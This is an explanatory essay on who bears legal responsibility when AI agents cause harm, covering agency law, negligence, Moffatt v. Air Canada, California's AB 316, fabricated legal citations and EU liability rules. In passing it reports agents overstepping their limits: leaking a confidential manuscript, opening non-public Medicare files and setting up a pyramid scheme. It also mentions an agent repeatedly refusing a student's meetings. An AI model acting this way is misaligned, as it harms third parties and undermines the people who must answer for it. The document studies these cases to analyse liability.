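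A user's permission may not be enough to make an agent's actions lawful. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts to shop for them. The customers had agreed to this but Amazon had not, and the judge thought Amazon would probably win under the laws on unauthorised computer access. The order was preliminary, and an appeals court soon put it on hold. Amazon sued Perplexity and not the customers, but by the judge's reasoning, a user who gives an agent her password may have no right to grant that access.

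### When someone suffers harm

The co-author whose manuscript leaked made no contract with the agent's user through the agent, so contract rules do not help her and she needs a rule about harm.

An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is called vicarious liability. The group leader seems to be in a position like an employer's, since she chose the AI agent and benefits from its work, but software cannot commit the legal wrong that the rule requires because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which many courts consult, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. To extend the rule to AI agents, a court would have to decide what it means for a program to be careless. If the group leader herself was careless in setting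 up the agent, the university may have to pay as her employer.

Negligence is the more usual route. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on AI, gives a hypothetical example in which a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars but skips safety tests to save money. A car comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. She must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered loss. She does not have to prove that anyone foresaw this particular acceleration, because road closures are common and the company should have tested for them. The legal test is close to the philosophical view that blame requires foresight of a kind of harm, not of a particular act.

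If the group leader gave her agent access to confidential files and set no limits, the co-author could probably show carelessness. Proving a loss that the law recognises would be harder. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and the chance to publish first is hard to value. The co-author might do better with a claim for breach of confidence or of a collaboration agreement. The student who lost her supervision has an even weaker case. American courts have generally rejected claims for negligent teaching, so the university's complaints procedure is probably her best option.

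If several parties were negligent, the law also has to divide liability among them. In California, a victim can usually collect her whole financial loss from any one of them, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. A co-author who won €3,000 for financial loss could therefore claim it all from the provider, which could then seek a contribution from the group leader.

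### Blaming the machine in court

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline later refused to pay because another page on its website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

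In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

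Air Canada also argued that the customer could have found the correct rule by following the chatbot's link. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Air Canada could check the chatbot's answers against its own policy much more easily than a customer could. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave advice, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a company whose AI agent books the wrong fare. Reasonable care may require less of a private person who delegates to AI, because she cannot test a system as thoroughly as an airline can.

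A California statute, AB 316, bars the same excuse. It became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and stops defendants from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm". The text in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, with no exception for private users. If the co-author sued in California, the group leader could not defend herself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to send the manuscript.

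The California Legislature's analysis calls the bill largely preemptive, because no court had yet ruled on this defence. Defendants had relied instead on free speech, on a federal law that protects websites, or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. The danger was that they might begin to invoke the established tort rule that an independent event can break the causal chain between someone's carelessness and the harm. A company that skipped its safety tests could then argue that the AI's decision was such an event.

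TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and would exclude arguments about foreseeability. The statute's wording largely resolves these concerns. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and a plaintiff who alleges negligence must still prove it. The statute therefore removes an excuse based on lack of control (the control condition) but keeps one based on lack of knowledge (the epistemic condition).

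The two excuses may be hard to separate in practice. The group leader cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but she can argue that no reasonable person would have expected what it did. The same record of the agent departing from its instructions could support both claims, and courts will have to decide how far she can use it.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Some of the clearest cases of people answering for work they gave to AI involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One said he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, and he had asked it whether these were real. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after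 the court questioned them.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case, one lawyer used his firm's AI tool to add citations to a filing, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. Two colleagues signed the document without reading it. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the others $1,000 each. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, and she cannot pass that duty to a colleague or a program.

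In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from court decisions were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and had not read the result before filing it. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, because that side's lawyers had not noticed the invented material either.

These lawyers had no good excuse, because a legal database shows within minutes whether a case exists, and each document had no effect until it was signed. The group leader has no comparable way to check whether her agent was right to refuse a meeting, and the agent sends its messages without waiting for her. Courts can fairly impose a strict duty to check on anyone who delegates work when checking is quick and gives a definite answer, but the citation cases offer little guidance on work that nobody could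 realistically review item by item.

### Defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a provider can be liable for a defect even if the provider was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to learn after release. The court can also order the provider to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume one once the victim has shown that it is likely. These two powers can help people who have no access to an agent's logs.

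Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. These losses include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. A family could claim if a defective agent deleted the only copies of its photographs. Jason Lemkin could not have claimed for his company's database, even in Europe. The co-author could not claim either, because her loss is professional and financial. The student could claim only if losing her supervision had caused her a medically recognised illness.

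Where the directive does apply, it favours victims over providers. If a defect and a delegator's poor instructions together injure a third party, the provider still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the delegator. If the delegator is the victim, a court can reduce her compensation because of her carelessness.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

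The EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance. Article 4 covers AI literacy, Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 26 adds duties for organisations that use those systems.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, original wording | Providers and deployers | Take measures to give staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, enough AI literacy |
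| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can understand, monitor, override and stop |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

These provisions impose no duty on private users, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who lets an agent sell her old bicycle has no duty under the Act to learn anything first, and nobody has a duty under Article 4 to teach her. But the group leader uses her agent for work. If the university supplies it, the university is the deployer and Article 4 covers her literacy.

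The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed removing companies' duty under Article 4 and having the Commission and the member states encourage them to train their staff instead. An employee whose employer blamed her for an agent's mistake would then find it harder to reply that the employer had owed her training. The proposal did nothing for private users. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Articles 14 and 26 apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

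Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect "unexpected performance". Baum and colleagues argue that, for an AI agent, this should include patterns across many actions, such as the repeated refusals to one student. Providers would then have to supply records that reveal such patterns, but this is their interpretation, not a court's. Because the article also requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, Baum and colleagues think only a case-by-case assessment can show whether an agent that falls short of their own standards also breaches Article 14.

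An ordinary mail agent is probably not high-risk, a label the Act reserves mainly for listed uses such as deciding who gets into a university or sorting job applications. But if the group leader tells her agent to rank applicants for a doctoral position, she may have moved it into a listed use that its provider never intended. Under Article 25, a party that does this can take on the provider's duties. Few delegators are likely to know that a single instruction could change their legal position in this way.

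### Where the law finds no one

Criminal law depends more on a person's state of mind. Krook describes a case in which a user asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is guilty, since neither intended a crime, and that any hired helpers are guilty only if they knew what they were doing. English law can hold a person guilty of a crime he commits through someone who is unaware of it, but only if he intended the crime.

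Krook also considers a user who plans one crime and whose agent commits a more serious one of the same kind. He relies on a 1985 Privy Council decision to argue that the user would be guilty if she had foreseen the more serious crime as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intention. The gap in English law is therefore wider than Krook suggests. However, he goes too far in claiming that the absence of liability removes any deterrent. The victims could still sue for negligence, and a user who kept the scheme running after discovering the more serious crime would have the intention she had lacked.

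Civil claims also have practical limits. Scott Shambaugh could not sue an operator whose name he did not know. Litigation is also slow. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego noted in a letter supporting AB 316 that a typical appeal alone takes about a year and a half in California. Moffatt could pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has an inexpensive tribunal for small disputes.

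Sometimes there is no delegating user to sue. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company had to answer for it at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026. OpenAI could not point to a customer's careless instruction, so there was no argument about who should have specified what. At such a hearing, members of parliament can demand a public explanation without proof of a loss, but they cannot award compensation to the people whose files were opened.
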